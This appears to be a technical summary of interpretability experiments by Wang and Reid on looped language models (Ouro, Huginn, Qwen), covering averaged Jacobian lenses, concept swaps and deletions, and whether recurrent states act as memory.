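For a single prompt, the Jacobian over two passes is the product of the Jacobians for each pass, but this doesn't generally hold for Jacobians averaged over prompts. Suppose the derivative is 2 at both passes on one prompt and 0 at both on another. The derivatives over both passes are 4 and 0, which average to 2. The average derivative for each pass is 1, so the product of the averages is 1.

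In all three models, the averaged matrix also became much weaker with distance from the target, because the Jacobians of different prompts no longer pointed in similar directions and so cancelled when averaged. In Ouro, the matrix's size on Wang and Reid's scale fell from about 1.3–1.5 close to the target to 0.13–0.3 more than one loop away.

One test of whether the averaged Jacobian preserves a specific idea used the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The riddle doesn't contain the word "Italy", but the models represent Italy on the way to the answer. In Qwen, the averaged Jacobian still carried "Italy" over 39 layers. In Ouro, it carried "Italy" to the end of the same loop but not from the second loop to the third, although separate checks found Italy represented in both.

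The estimated states matched the true states more closely in Ouro, where the transfer failed (cosine similarity 0.31–0.45), than in Qwen, where it succeeded (0.19). A linear map can therefore get more of the state right and still miss the part that matters for an attribution.

Wang and Reid attribute the loss to Ouro's training, which requires the state at the end of each loop to predict a token. Each loop therefore turns its results into a form close to words, and the next loop converts them back nonlinearly. Huginn's training has no such requirement, and its averaged Jacobian worked over about two passes.

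In Huginn, the averaged matrices leading to the eighth and twelfth passes were almost identical at matching distances, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. But when Wang and Reid multiplied such matrices together, as in a linear recurrence with a fixed matrix, the products had a similarity of only 0.25–0.84 to the average measured directly over the whole distance. In Ouro, the similarity was 0.94–1.00 across the ends of loops, but "Italy" did not cross those boundaries.

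#### Swapping and removing concepts

The lens also assigns each word a direction in the state. Wang and Reid used these directions to swap one concept for another in the middle of a computation and counted how often the answer changed to the one the new concept implies.

| Model | Where they made the swap | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Middle layers | 42% |
| Ouro | Loops 2 to 4 | 38% |
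| Ouro | Loop 2 only | 21% |
| Ouro | Loop 3 only | 29% |
| Ouro | Loop 4 only | 25% |
| Huginn | Last three lens windows | 13% |
| Huginn | Last window only | 13% |
| Huginn | Second-to-last window only | 3% |

A lens's window is the short stretch of passes before its target where the lens works. Huginn's low scores are partly due to its limited ability, since it answered only 44% of the questions correctly without any swap.

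In Ouro, a swap in loop 2 often took effect at first but was later reversed. In the failed trials, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 among all possible tokens at the end of loop 2. By loop 4 it had fallen to 44, and the original answer was back in first place. The later loops evidently recomputed the original answer from the rest of the text.

Similarly, when Wang and Reid deleted the direction of a single concept in loop 2, all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct. Deleting the ten directions that best reconstructed the state left only six correct. Deleting ten directions for random words left 87–97% of answers intact across the three models, so the damage depended on which directions were deleted.

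These results make it harder to check attributions with interventions. If removing a state has no effect, the network may not have used it, or later steps may have rebuilt what was missing. An attribution that gives the second loop a large share could be correct for the undisturbed run and still fail a test that removes a single direction.

#### A state that looks like a memory

Huginn seemed to store its answers. When it was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable by the second or third pass and stayed readable through the sixteenth. Wang and Reid tested whether the state was holding the answer by replacing the input that the core receives at every pass with the input from a prompt that differed in one word.

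The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the replacement began at the twelfth pass. The old answer faded within about two passes. Huginn was therefore recomputing the answer from the input at every pass. Attributing the answer to the second pass because it first appeared there would miss the main path, which runs from the repeated input through the last few passes.

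Wang and Reid acknowledge that the lens can't detect content that doesn't currently influence the target, such as a word the model is only holding for later. They studied one pretrained model of each type, and Ouro and Huginn differ in training, size and treatment of the input, so the experiments can't isolate the cause of each difference. Their negative results are for an average over prompts. On a single prompt, the product of the Jacobians across Ouro's loops is still the exact derivative, but a derivative may be inaccurate for changes as large as these swaps.
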